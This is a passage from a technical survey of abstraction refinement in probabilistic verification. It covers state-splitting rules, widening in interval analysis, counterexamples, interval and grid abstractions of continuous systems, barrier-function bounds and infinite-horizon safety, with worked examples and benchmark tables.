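If there is a risk threshold, the program can also stop once the upper bound falls to the threshold or the lower bound rises above it. In the experiments, the starting groups are the initial states, the target states and all other states.

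In the example of the machine with the technician, the program finds the states to split by comparing player 1's choices for the two bounds. Player 1 always picks "new" for the lower bound of 0 and "worn" for the upper bound of 1. Because these choices differ, the program separates the two states, and both bounds become 1/6.

### Choosing what to split

Kattenbelt and colleagues propose two splitting rules based on differences of this sort. Strategy-based splitting takes one optimal strategy for each bound. In every group where player 1's choices differ between the two strategies, it separates the states corresponding to the lower-bound choice, those corresponding to the upper-bound choice, and the rest.

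In each group, value-based splitting finds all the states, including tied ones, that player 1 could pick to attain the lower bound, and all those that player 1 could pick to attain the upper bound. It then splits the group into up to four parts, depending on whether a state is in only the first set, only the second, both or neither.

An example with five states, $s_0$ to $s_4$, shows the difference. The quantity is the maximum expected number of steps to reach $s_4$.

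| Round | Group to split | Bounds | Choice for the lower bound | Choice for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$ | 2 to ∞ | $s_3$ | $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which have identical options |
| 2 | $s_0, s_1, s_2$ | 4 to ∞ | $s_2$ | $s_0$ or $s_1$, which are tied |

After the first round, both rules have separated $s_3$ from the others. In the second round, strategy-based splitting uses only one of the tied strategies, so it puts $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ in three separate groups. Value-based splitting keeps $s_0$ and $s_1$ together, which gives a smaller abstraction.

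### Why there is always something to split

If the gap between the bounds is positive, player 1's choices for the two bounds differ in at least one group, and the program can split that group. To see why for the maximum failure probability, suppose player 1 made the same choice for both bounds in every group. Only player 2's choices would remain, and player 2 maximises in both calculations, so the bounds would be equal. Kattenbelt and colleagues prove for both rules that a positive gap guarantees such a group.

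The group to split need not be the one with the widest gap, and a split may not immediately improve the bound for the initial state. In the experiments, the bounds for the initial state sometimes stayed level for several rounds and then changed suddenly, partly because the rules are meant to improve the bounds of all groups.

The loop always ends for a finite model, because every round creates at least one new group and the bounds are exact once each state has its own group. It also ends for an infinite model whose states fall into finitely many classes of equivalent (bisimilar) states. Two states are equivalent if they have the same options, where two options count as the same if they give the same probability of moving to each class. Neither rule separates equivalent states, so there can never be more groups than classes.

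With infinitely many classes, the loop may run forever. Suppose that a system starts with one spare part. In each step it gains a spare with probability 2/3 or loses one with probability 1/3, and it fails when it has none left. The true failure probability is 0.5. It is different for every number of spares, so no two states are equivalent. The loop separates one number after another from the rest:

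| Last remaining group | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more spares | 0.333 | 1 |
| 5 or more spares | 0.484 | 1 |
| 10 or more spares | 0.4995 | 1 |

The lower bound approaches the true value, but the upper bound stays the same. In the last group, player 1 can pick the smallest number of spares at every step, so the system always leaves the group eventually, however many spares it has actually collected.

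No other finite grouping gives a tighter bound. Suppose the smallest upper bound among the groups were below 1, and take a state in a group with that bound. The group's bound is at least the weighted average of the bounds for one spare fewer and one spare more. Neither of these can be below the smallest bound, so both must equal it. Repeating the argument with one spare fewer each time leads to the failure state, but its bound is 1, a contradiction.

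### How small the abstractions become

Kattenbelt and colleagues tested the loop on five network protocols and distributed algorithms. They stopped when $(U-L)/U$ for the initial state fell below $10^{-4}$. These are the results for the largest model of each:

| Model | Concrete states | Strategy-based: abstract states | Steps | Seconds | Value-based: abstract states | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
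| Zeroconf | 2,092,513 | 1,720 | 217 | 4,293 | 855 | 128 | 3,300 |
| Wireless LAN | 1,295,218 | 5,569 | 406 | 4,512 | 3,605 | 406 | 4,625 |
| CSMA/CD (Ethernet) | 2,221,189 | 3,297 | 266 | 3,687 | 3,176 | 267 | 3,580 |
| FireWire | 84,152 | 7,956 | 203 | 833 | 5,572 | 2,379 | 7,681 |
| Consensus | 1,257,216 | 9,987 | 282 | 39,803 | 4,144 | 1,027 | 34,133 |

Value-based splitting always gave the smaller abstraction, but on FireWire it took over ten times as many steps and nine times as long. The reduction in size ranged from a factor of 15 for FireWire to about 2,400 for Zeroconf.

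How the reduction scales also depends on the model. When the number of addresses in Zeroconf rises from 32 to 128, the concrete model almost quadruples in size, while the abstraction shrinks slightly, from 883 states to 855. In the consensus models, doubling a parameter roughly doubles both the concrete model and the abstraction, so the reduction stays at a factor of about 300. For Zeroconf with eight devices and 64 addresses, the loop's automatic grouping ended with 877 abstract states, slightly fewer than the 881 in the earlier hand-made grouping.

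These abstractions saved no time overall. The prototype first built the full model and then rebuilt the game from it in every round. The model checker PRISM was faster when it simply solved the full model:

| Model | Building games | Splitting | Solving games | Total | PRISM on the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 3,287 s | 6 s | 7 s | 3,300 s | 270 s |
| FireWire (strategy-based) | 151 s | 0.2 s | 681 s | 833 s | 25 s |
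| Consensus | 21,837 s | 13 s | 12,278 s | 34,133 s | 14,956 s |

If building time were excluded, the loop would be much faster on Zeroconf, slightly faster on consensus and no faster on FireWire. Each round starts value iteration from the previous round's lower bounds, which are still valid after a split, and doesn't recompute groups whose bounds already coincide. This shortens solving considerably, by almost 42,000 seconds on the consensus model. The loop has the same stopping defect as standard value iteration, so the measured gap between the bounds can be too small and the loop can end too early.

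When failure is rare, a small relative tolerance on the probability of success can allow a large relative error in the probability of failure. For Zeroconf, the tolerance applied to the minimum probability that the device configures itself correctly, which is close to 1. A relative gap of $10^{-4}$ therefore allows an error of almost 0.0001 in the failure probability, about three times the true value in the earlier example with eight devices and 32 addresses.

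Storm avoids building the full model. As Hensel and colleagues describe, it derives its first groups of states from the property and encodes which transitions exist between groups as logical formulas, which it passes to a solver. This step often takes the most computation. The alternative, merging only equivalent states, keeps the results exact but usually requires the full model. It can also leave far more groups than are needed to check one property, because it preserves the results for a whole class of properties.

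### Loops in programs and the widening step

When a program has too many states to list, tools often use predicate abstraction, which groups states by predicates, or yes-or-no conditions such as $x < 5$. All states that satisfy the same predicates form a group, and adding a predicate splits groups. Esparza and Gaiser show in *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* that predicate abstraction can handle loops badly, and they propose using other descriptions, such as intervals.

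Their main example is a program that tries to receive up to 100 packets over a network:

1. While it has received fewer than 100 packets, it asks for another. Each time, the connection breaks with probability 0.01, and the program leaves the loop.
2. If it has received at least one packet by then, it ends successfully.
3. If it has received none, it tries to repair the connection. The environment decides whether the repair fails, which counts as failure, or works, in which case the program starts again.

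Failure is possible only if the connection breaks before the first packet arrives. The failure probability then reaches its maximum of 0.01 if the environment makes the repair fail, and is 0 if every repair works. The full MDP has more than 400 states, mostly because it counts packets.

An interval analysis replaces the exact packet count with a range, which is 0 to 0 at the start and 1 to 1 after one packet. Continuing this way would take 100 passes through the loop, so the analysis uses widening. A widening operator combines an old range and a new one into a range that contains both, and it guarantees that the ranges stop growing after finitely many applications. If an end of the range has moved outward, the usual operator for intervals moves that end to infinity. Here the upper end has risen from 0 to 1, so the new range is "0 or more".

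This range covers every possible count, so the analysis is sound and finishes quickly. But the range also contains 0, so the abstraction allows the program to receive fifty packets, lose the connection and then behave as if it had received none. Player 2, who in this version resolves the choices that abstraction adds, can also keep the count below 100, so the connection is certain to break eventually. The bounds on the maximum failure probability are 0.01 and 1.

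Delaying the widening solves this. If the analysis goes through the loop twice before it widens, the widened range no longer contains 0. In the abstraction, the count is then at least 1 after the first packet, which rules out failure. Both bounds on the maximum become exactly 0.01, but the bounds on the minimum are still 0 and 0.01. Allowing a million packets instead of 100 would enlarge the concrete model but not this abstraction.

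Another of Esparza and Gaiser's programs fails with probability exactly 0.5. To prove this, a verifier must show that a variable $c$ stays small while a loop counter $i$ runs past 100. PASS, which uses predicate abstraction, goes through the loop one iteration at a time and looks for a predicate to rule out each spurious failure it finds. Most of the predicates it found compare $c$ with a multiple of $i$, although a fixed limit on $c$ would have been enough. These predicates rule out the current failure, but similar failures remain possible after more iterations. Interval analysis finds the limit easily, because the range of $c$ stops growing on its own and widening does not change it.

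PASS didn't finish within ten minutes on this program or on a similar one with a random choice inside the loop. The interval method found the exact answer for both in under ten seconds. PASS solved the first program after three refinements when a user added the condition $i > 3$ by hand, so the difficulty is finding the right predicate.

Intervals also miss some properties of programs. In another example, a variable starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and then moves up or down in steps of 5. The maximum probability that it ends at 1 is 0.5, because a variable that starts at 0 always remains a multiple of 5. Intervals can't represent this, but a description that records remainders gives the exact answer after one iteration. PASS had bounds of 0.5 and 0.7 after ten minutes. On Zeroconf, however, PASS did better than intervals.

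Delaying every widening would unroll every loop, so the analysis needs a rule for choosing where to delay. Esparza and Gaiser compare three. The depth rule delays all widenings up to a fixed number of steps from the start. It did poorly on their small programs because it doesn't take probabilities into account. The mass rule ranks places by the probability of the path leading there multiplied by the remaining gap, and it did poorly on Zeroconf. The third rule uses depth near the start and mass further away, and it worked well on both the small programs and Zeroconf.

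### Counterexamples that are small models

The loop described so far needs no threshold, but counterexample-guided refinement starts from a specific claim, such as "the failure probability is at most 0.1". If the abstraction satisfies the claim, the concrete system does too. If the abstraction violates it, the verifier extracts a counterexample from the abstraction and checks whether the concrete system can behave the same way. If it can, the claim is false; otherwise, the verifier uses the counterexample to decide where to refine the abstraction.

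In a system without probabilities, a single run that ends in failure can be a counterexample, but refuting a bound on failure probability usually takes more than one. In the slow system from earlier, no single failing run has a probability above $10^{-7}$. To refute the claim that the failure probability is at most 0.1, we have to add up the probabilities of the 1.1 million shortest failing runs. The claim that it is less than 0.5 is also false, because the true value is exactly 0.5, but no finite set of failing runs has probabilities that add up to 0.5.

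Chadha and Viswanathan use a small MDP as the counterexample in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008). For the slow system, three states and a loop are enough to represent all the failing runs. Chadha and Viswanathan show that sets of runs, tree-shaped models and Markov chains are each too limited to serve as counterexamples for the safety properties they consider, some of which are more complex than a limit on failure probability.

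Their counterexample also records which abstract state each of its states corresponds to. It is genuine only if the concrete system can imitate the small MDP while staying within the corresponding groups. Without this condition, a similar pattern in an unrelated part of the system could make a spurious counterexample look genuine.

Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A minimal counterexample, which would no longer violate the claim if it lost any state or transition, can be found in polynomial time. Kattenbelt and colleagues point out that the framework came without an implementation. Storm does generate counterexamples, each of which is the smallest part of the model's program text that violates the property.

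The early version of PASS, which used merged models, needed sets of runs to refute a claim. Game-based refinement doesn't need them, because its lower bound can refute a claim directly.

### Refining only what affects the answer

Splitting one group can cause a lot of further work, because the program has to rebuild the transitions into the group and may then need to split the states those transitions come from. *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* presents SYMAR, a method that avoids most of this work for probabilistic timed automata, which are models with random moves and clocks. Each abstract state combines a location with a range of clock values.

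Suppose an action leads to location A with probability 0.6 and to location B with probability 0.4. From A the system can reach the target only if the action happened at time 0, and from B only if it happened at time 1. A coarse game doesn't record the time of the action, so it gives bounds of 0 and 1 for both locations, and the upper bound for the whole system is 1. The usual remedy is to split A and B and rebuild the transitions into them.

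SYMAR leaves A and B whole and attaches to each a table of bounds for different clock values. It then works backwards to find which entries can occur together:

| Time of the action | Probability from A | Probability from B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Any other time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fourth combination, with probability 1 from both locations, would require the action to happen at two different times, so SYMAR discards it. The maximum is therefore 0.6.

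The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, so SYMAR normally keeps only the combinations with the highest upper and lower bounds and covers the rest with one deliberately loose entry. If the best behaviour depends on that entry, SYMAR computes all the combinations. It also explores the model from the initial state outwards, following the most promising behaviour first, so it never refines regions that can't affect the answer.

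SYMAR was up to 108 times faster than PRISM's older game-based loop on PRISM's benchmarks. On one FireWire problem, SYMAR needed a graph with 37 nodes, while PRISM's loop needed 86,380 abstract states and 73 rounds. Tripling the deadline in the query did not change the size of SYMAR's graph. On the larger models, SYMAR spent most of its time solving the coarse game that guides the search.

SYMAR's bounds are sound at every stage, but they are not guaranteed to meet. If the model contains cycles, a loose bound can depend on itself and never improve, although the bounds did close on every benchmark. SYMAR stops when the gap is at most twice the tolerance, because the midpoint is then within the tolerance of the true value. For a safety claim, however, only the upper bound is sound, and it may exceed the true value by the whole gap.

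Refinement can also produce too many groups when strategies differ in unimportant ways. In the continuous-time models that Braitling and colleagues study, the best choice can depend on the elapsed time. Their tool measures how close each choice is to the optimal one, which makes the splits coarser. It also starts at low precision and raises it step by step, so the early rounds are fast.

### Splitting the cells of a continuous state space

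For a system with continuous states, the groups are cells of a grid, and splitting them all is expensive. The cell with the widest gap isn't always the best one to split. Suppose that the system moves from its starting cell to one of three others:

| Cell | Probability of reaching it | Bounds on failure from there | Contribution to the gap at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.0180 |
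| B | 0.099 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.0396 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 to 1 | 0.0010 |

The total gap at the start is 0.0586. Improving the bounds of cell B can remove almost 0.04 of this gap, while improving those of cell C, which are vacuous, can remove at most 0.001. These limits are the probability of reaching each cell multiplied by the gap between its bounds, the same product that Esparza and Gaiser use to decide where to delay widening. In an interval MDP, the probabilities of reaching the cells are uncertain, so this ranking is only a guide.

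An analyst can also improve a cell's intervals without adding abstract states. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) divides each cell into pieces called voxels. The controller may use a different input in each voxel, for instance to steer every part of the cell towards the same target. The method computes intervals for each voxel, then gives the cell the smallest lower limit and the largest upper limit. Using more voxels makes the abstraction more accurate but takes more time to compute.

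Even without double counting, splitting cells can loosen a bound, because the new boundaries can fall in worse places than the old ones. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* discusses this for random delays. Suppose one timer runs for between 3 and 4 seconds and another for between 0 and 4 seconds, both uniformly at random. The first timer ends before the second with probability 1/8. The abstraction keeps the first timer's range whole and divides the second's into equal parts. When the second timer's duration falls in a part that overlaps the range from 3 to 4 seconds, the abstraction allows either timer to end first.

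| Parts for the second timer | Parts that overlap 3 to 4 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

Going from three parts to five raises the bound, but going from three to six would not, because six parts keep all the old boundaries. The paper suggests that requiring each refinement to keep the old boundaries might make refinement reliable. It also conjectures that the error vanishes as the intervals of all the random delays shrink, but this remains unproved.

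For discrete-time systems, *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* gives a condition, called vanishing ambiguity, which guarantees that the refinement loop reaches any positive tolerance in finite time. The condition is that the largest distance between two distributions in the same abstract state shrinks to zero as the cell size does. This distance depends on how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and how far it has to move.

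Set-valued MDPs meet the condition. Each noise cell leads to a small cluster of neighbouring cells, so the adversary can move the noise cell's probability only a short distance. Interval MDPs built from the same reachable sets may not meet the condition. Extending Gracia and Lahijanian's earlier example from five noise cells to $n$, each with probability $1/n$, shows why. Noise cell $i$ still leads to region $i$ or $i+1$. We assume that failure is certain from the first $n/2 + 1$ regions and impossible from the others.

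| Noise cells | Upper bound, interval MDP | Upper bound, set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.501 |

As in the original example, the interval MDP's adversary can count noise cells twice, so it can put twice the correct probability on the dangerous half and none on the other, no matter how fine the cells are. This problem comes from building the intervals from reachable sets. Methods that compute the tightest possible intervals do converge for some simpler systems, such as those with additive Gaussian noise.

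The theorem for set-valued MDPs assumes a known model, a fixed horizon, a bounded safe region, and dynamics and noise without sudden jumps. The program can choose new cells based on earlier results, as long as the size of the largest cell shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rule that splits only the highest-ranked cells and never splits some of the others. It also doesn't limit how many cells the loop needs before it stops. The paper describes existing refinement algorithms for such abstractions as heuristic.

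## Continuous states: cell size and time horizon

For many continuous systems, small enough cells bring the bounds as close to the true failure probability as we like. The cell size needed depends on how quickly the transition probabilities change from point to point and on how many steps the bound covers. Laurenti and Lahijanian compare several methods on a system simple enough to check by hand.

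A point starts between -0.25 and 0.25 on a line. At each step it moves by a normally distributed random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. It fails if it leaves the safe set, $[-1, 1]$, within ten steps. The failure probability is highest when the point starts at either end of the starting range, where it is 0.0116.

### The worst point in each cell

To get an upper bound, the verifier cuts the safe set into cells $C_1, C_2, \dots$ and treats everything outside it as one more cell. It stores one number per cell, $u_n(i)$, for the failure probability with $n$ steps left. The outside cell always has the value 1, and the others start at 0. Let $T(C_j \mid x)$ be the probability of moving from the point $x$ to the cell $C_j$. Then

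$$u_{n+1}(i) = \max_{x \in C_i} \sum_j T(C_j \mid x)\, u_n(j).$$

The result is sound by induction. Suppose the stored numbers for $n$ steps are at least as high as the true failure probability at every point. The sum at any point $x$ averages these numbers, so it is at least the true failure probability from $x$ with $n+1$ steps left. The maximum over the cell is at least as high as the sum at $x$, so it is also at least that probability.

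The slack comes from taking the maximum over each cell at every step. In the random walk, the worst point of a cell is its outer edge. The walk lands in the middle of a cell on average, so the calculation in effect pushes it outwards by half a cell width per step. Over ten steps, this adds up to a shift of 0.5 with cells of width 0.1 and 0.1 with cells of width 0.02. The start is only 0.75 from the edge of the safe set. A walk that drifted outwards at these rates would fail with a probability of a little over 0.2 with the wider cells and a little over 0.02 with the narrower ones.

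Verifiers usually replace the exact maximum with an interval abstraction, which needs only the smallest and largest probability of each move. With wide cells, the probability of moving from the cell between 0 and 0.1 to the cell between 0.2 and 0.3 is 0.02 from the inner edge and 0.14 from the outer edge. With narrow cells, the limits for a move of the same length are much closer together, at 0.009 and 0.013.

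These limits are easy to compute when the noise is normal. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) rotates and rescales the space so that the noise is the same in every direction. The probability of landing in a box then has a single peak as a function of the starting point. Standard optimisation software finds the maximum, and the minimum is at a corner of the starting cell.

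For the random walk, the interval chain gives an upper bound of 0.249 with 20 cells of width 0.1, and 0.025 with 100 cells of width 0.02. Both bounds are close to those for the drifting walk, so most of the slack comes from the outward push and little from spurious distributions.

### One point per cell plus an error term

An older method picks one representative point in each cell, such as the midpoint, and uses that point's transition probabilities for the whole cell. This gives an ordinary Markov chain, which any probabilistic model checker can solve. But the failure probability computed from this chain can be too low or too high, so it isn't an upper bound until we add an upper bound on the error.

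Suppose that moving the starting point by a distance $r$ changes the probability of landing in any given set by at most $Kr$. Let $d$ be the largest distance from any point to the representative point of its cell. With no steps left, the chain makes no error. Now suppose that its error with $n$ steps left is at most $nKd$, and add one more step. Two things can go wrong:

- The chain uses the transition probabilities of the representative point, not those of the actual point. This changes the average failure probability after the step by at most $Kd$, because failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1.
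- The numbers that the chain averages are themselves wrong by up to $nKd$, so their average can be wrong by the same amount.

The total is at most $(n+1)Kd$. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the true failure probability $p$ and the chain's answer $\hat p$ therefore satisfy

$$|p - \hat p| \le H K d.$$

For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the constant is $K = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which is about 4 for the random walk.

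| Cell width | Distance $d$ | Error term $HKd$ | Actual error of the interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.237 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.013 |

With the wide cells, the error term is vacuous, since no two probabilities differ by more than 1. With the narrow cells, the chain's failure probability is probably close to 0.0116, but we can only prove an upper bound of about 0.41 from it. Reducing the error term to 0.01 would take 4,000 cells.

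Published versions of the formula can be cruder. *FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) describes a software tool that multiplies the horizon by the cell diameter, the volume of the state space and the steepest slope of the probability density. For normal noise, *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) gives this slope as $1/(\sigma^2\sqrt{2\pi e})$, which is about 24 here. The error terms for the random walk are then 48 and 9.7, because the formula applies the steepest slope everywhere. The tool can instead use a separate slope for each pair of cells, but even then the error terms are at least 8 and 1.6. Formulas of this kind are still in use, for example in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026).

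If the model also has a continuous range of actions, the tool must also pick representative actions, and the formula gains a term for the distance between them. Without that term, an environment that chooses an action between the representative ones could cause more failures than the bound allows.

### Why the interval bound does better

The error term adds $Kd$ at every step, wherever the system is. For the random walk with wide cells, $Kd$ is 0.2. We can compare this with the effect that the starting point within a cell really has when only one step is left:

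| Cell | Failure from the midpoint | Failure from the worst point | Difference | $Kd$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 0.191 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.2 |

The formula is about right in the outermost cell and far too pessimistic in the middle, where the walk spends most of its time. An error in the transition probabilities matters only if it moves probability between cells with different failure probabilities. Near the centre, all the cells within reach have failure probabilities close to 0, so such an error has almost no effect. The interval calculation reflects this because it multiplies each transition probability by the failure value of the cell it leads to, whereas the derivation of the error term used only the bounds 0 and 1 on those values.

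According to Gracia and Lahijanian, an analyst who uses one point per cell computes the error separately and adds it to the result at the end, whereas an interval abstraction includes the error in the model. The interval abstraction's upper bound is therefore a probability in some model, so it can't exceed 1.

Two sets of experiments compare the methods on systems with two continuous variables. Cauchi and colleagues use a linear system that must stay in a square for two steps. *StocHy* (2019), which presents another software tool, uses a model of a room whose temperature and carbon dioxide level must stay within limits for three steps.

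| System | Cells | Error term, one point per cell | Gap between interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 361 | 1 or more | 0.211 |
| | 2,601 | 0.995 | 0.082 |
| | 3,721 | 0.832 | 0.068 |
| Room | 576 | 1 or more | 0.236 |
| | 3,481 | 1 or more | 0.098 |
| | 4,225 | 0.900 | 0.089 |

The comparison even favours the older method, because its error term applies in both directions and so is only half the width of the range it describes, while the interval gap is the full distance between the two bounds. On the linear system with 3,721 cells, the interval method took about half as long as the older method, but on the room with 3,481 cells, it took almost four times as long as a faster version of the older method. The interval method needs far fewer cells, however. With 576 cells, it took 87 seconds to reach a gap of 0.236, while the older method took 55 minutes with 4,225 cells and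 still had an error term of 0.9.

Longer horizons widen the difference. In experiments by Cauchi and colleagues, the older method's error term keeps growing with the number of steps, while the interval gap levels off in one system and eventually shrinks to zero in another.

Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the interval bound converges to the true value as the cells shrink, provided that the safe set is a bounded box cut into equal cells and the transition probabilities are continuous. The intervals must also be exact. With intervals built from reachable sets, the bound need not converge, as the earlier example with noise cells showed. The proof resembles the derivation of the error term, except that the worst point can be a whole cell width away from the actual point. It limits the error to roughly $HK$ times the cell width. For the random walk with narrow cells, this limit is 0.8, while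 the actual error is 0.013. Laurenti and Lahijanian therefore advise against using the theoretical rate to judge a result. Running the same calculation with minima gives a lower bound, and the gap between the two bounds is a much better guide.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function gives an upper bound without any cells. It is a function $B$ of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe point. Let $\eta$ be its largest value on the starting set, and let $\beta \ge 0$ be a limit on how much $B$ can rise in one step, on average, from any safe point. Then the probability of failing within $H$ steps is at most

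$$\eta + \beta H.$$

This follows from the average of $B$ over all runs, taken when each run fails or reaches the horizon. $B$ starts at or below $\eta$ and rises by at most $\beta$ per step on average, so this average is at most $\eta + \beta H$. Since $B$ is at least 1 when a run fails and nonnegative when a run reaches the horizon without failing, the failure probability is at most this average.

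For the random walk, $B(x) = x^2$ works. It is at least 1 outside $[-1, 1]$, and its largest value on the starting set is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. A step with variance 0.01 raises the average of $x^2$ by exactly 0.01, so the bound for ten steps is $0.0625 + 10 \times 0.01 = 0.1625$.

Laurenti and Lahijanian used optimisation programs to search for better barriers. Here are their results next to those of the other methods:

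| Method | Upper bound on failure within ten steps |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.0116 |
| Interval chain, cell width 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 12 or 16 | 0.161 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.173 |
| Neural network barrier | 0.198 |
| Interval chain, cell width 0.1 | 0.249 |
| One point per cell, width 0.02 | about 0.41 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.999 |
| Indicator function as barrier | 1 |
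| One point per cell, width 0.1 | 1 |

The quadratic barrier $x^2$ gives a bound of 0.1625, so the figure for degree 2 is due more to the search than to the limits of quadratic barriers. A high bound may only mean that the program missed a better barrier.

To give a useful bound, a barrier has to rise gradually towards the edge of the safe set, so that no single step raises it by much. The indicator function, which is 1 at unsafe points and 0 at safe ones, jumps at the edge instead. It equals the failure probability when no steps are left, and it gives $\eta = 0$. But a walk at the edge of the safe set leaves it in the next step with probability 0.5, so $\beta = 0.5$ and the ten-step bound is 5, which is vacuous.

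Even the best barrier gives a bound far above the true value, and raising the degree from 12 to 16 makes no difference. This is because $\beta$ is a single number for the whole safe set, so it has to cover the worst point at every step, even if the system hardly ever gets there. As a result, the same $\eta$ and $\beta$ also give valid bounds for longer horizons, which limits how low they can be. The walk fails within 60 steps with probability of about 0.39, so every barrier must satisfy $\eta + 60\beta \ge 0.39$. Since $\eta$ can't be negative, the ten-step bound $\eta + 10\beta$ is at least a sixth of this, or 0.065, for any barrier of this kind, whatever its shape. That is more than five times the true value. A grid has no such limit, because it stores a separate number for each cell and each number of remaining steps.

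Whether barriers are more conservative than abstractions, as Gracia and Lahijanian say they are, depends on the grid. At a risk threshold of 0.2, the polynomial barrier certifies the walk and the wide grid doesn't. At 0.05, only the narrow grid does. Barriers take less computation in simple cases. The narrow grid requires a small optimisation problem for each of its 100 cells at each of the ten steps, whereas finding a barrier is one larger problem. If the system's equations are linear or polynomial, an efficient solver can often solve it without dividing up the space. Otherwise the problem is usually non-convex, which means a solver may get stuck on a poor solution.

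### No limit on the horizon

The random walk becomes much more likely to fail as the horizon grows. Both general formulas keep growing at the same rate even after they pass 1.

| Steps | True failure probability | Barrier $x^2$ | Error term, cell width 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0116 | 0.1625 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.5625 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 4 |
| 1,000 | over 0.9999 | 10.06 | 40 |

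If the walk goes on forever, it is certain to fail. From any safe point, the probability of failing within the next 100 steps is more than 0.5, so the probability of surviving is below 0.5 after 100 steps, below 0.25 after 200, and tends to zero. An infinite-horizon upper bound of 1 is therefore exact for this system, so no refinement could lower it.

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, work out when failure is certain. They call a set absorbing if the system, once in it, stays there with probability 1. If the safe set is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously in a suitable sense, failure is certain from every starting point exactly when the safe set contains no absorbing subset. If it does contain one, a system that starts inside that subset never fails.

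Whether an absorbing subset exists depends on both the noise and the system's own motion. Compare the random walk with a system that halves its distance from the centre at each step before the noise is added:

| Motion | Noise | Probability of ever failing |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Normal | 1 |
| Random walk | Never larger than 0.3 | 1 |
| Halves its distance from the centre | Normal | 1 |
| Halves its distance from the centre | Never larger than 0.3 | 0 |

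Even with bounded noise, the random walk has no closed absorbing subset within the safe set, because such a subset would have a highest point, and from there the walk would move higher half the time. The system in the last row can't get further than $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$ from the centre, so it never leaves the safe set. With normal noise, it could leave any bounded set from any point, because arbitrarily large steps have positive probability. The same is true for any system with unbounded additive noise and a bounded safe set.

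The third row also shows that the exact probability of eventual failure can be useless for deciding whether to use a system for, say, ten years. Starting from 0.25, that system eventually fails with probability 1, but its probability of failing within a billion steps is below $10^{-8}$. For such systems, the probability of failure over a long finite horizon is more useful.

It also explains some surprisingly small gaps. *StocHy* reports an infinite-horizon safety test with normal noise in which a grid of four cells has a gap of 0.00004 between its bounds. The paper attributes the small errors partly to the system's tendency to move back towards the centre. But the probability of staying safe forever is 0 in this test, and even a coarse grid can establish that. Cauchi and colleagues point out that the interval gap in their experiments shrank to zero for the same reason. Neither result shows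 that the grid would be precise at horizons where the answer isn't obvious.

Infinite-horizon bounds are informative when the system can reach a region that it never leaves. Suppose a different walk starts at 0.25, moves up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, stops for good if it reaches 0, and fails if it reaches 1. With $B(x) = x$ as the barrier, the average of $B$ doesn't change from one step to the next, so $\beta = 0$ and the bound is 0.25 for every horizon, including an infinite one. This is also the exact probability of ever failing. The bound $\eta + \beta H$ grows with the horizon unless $\beta = 0$.

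A verifier can also turn such a question into one with a finite horizon. After 1,000 steps, fewer than one in 100,000 runs of this walk are still undecided. Adding the probability of being undecided to the probability of having failed therefore gives an upper bound that is almost exact. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, divide the problem in a similar way:

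1. Find a region inside the safe set that the system can't leave, whatever values the noise takes.
2. Bound the probability that the system reaches this region within a fixed number of steps without failing first.

One minus the probability in the second step is an upper bound on the probability of ever failing. The first step requires only the system's equations and the range of the noise, not its distribution. Wu and colleagues prove that, for noise with a bounded range, such a region exists if the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one starting point.

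If a controller chooses the actions, it only needs some way to keep the system in some region, but if the environment chooses them, the system must stay in the region whatever the environment chooses.

A small modelling error can invalidate an infinite-horizon guarantee. If a system that never fails is changed so that it fails with probability $10^{-6}$ in each step, each step is almost indistinguishable from before, but the probability of ever failing rises from 0 to 1. Tkachev and Abate use an argument of this kind to show why a bound on the error per step can't in general be extended to an infinite horizon.

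The same thing can happen to an interval abstraction. Its infinite-horizon upper bound stays below 1 only if some group of safe cells has an upper limit of exactly zero on the probability of leaving it. If a statistical margin raises the upper limit on the probability of failing in one step to $10^{-6}$ in every cell, the adversary can choose that probability at every step, and the bound becomes 1. Over 1,000 steps, the same margin would add at most about 0.001 to the bound.

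## Large world models: many dimensions and learned components

The random walk in the previous examples has one continuous variable. Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells, so a grid that takes almost no computation in one dimension can be too large to compute in three.

### What a grid costs

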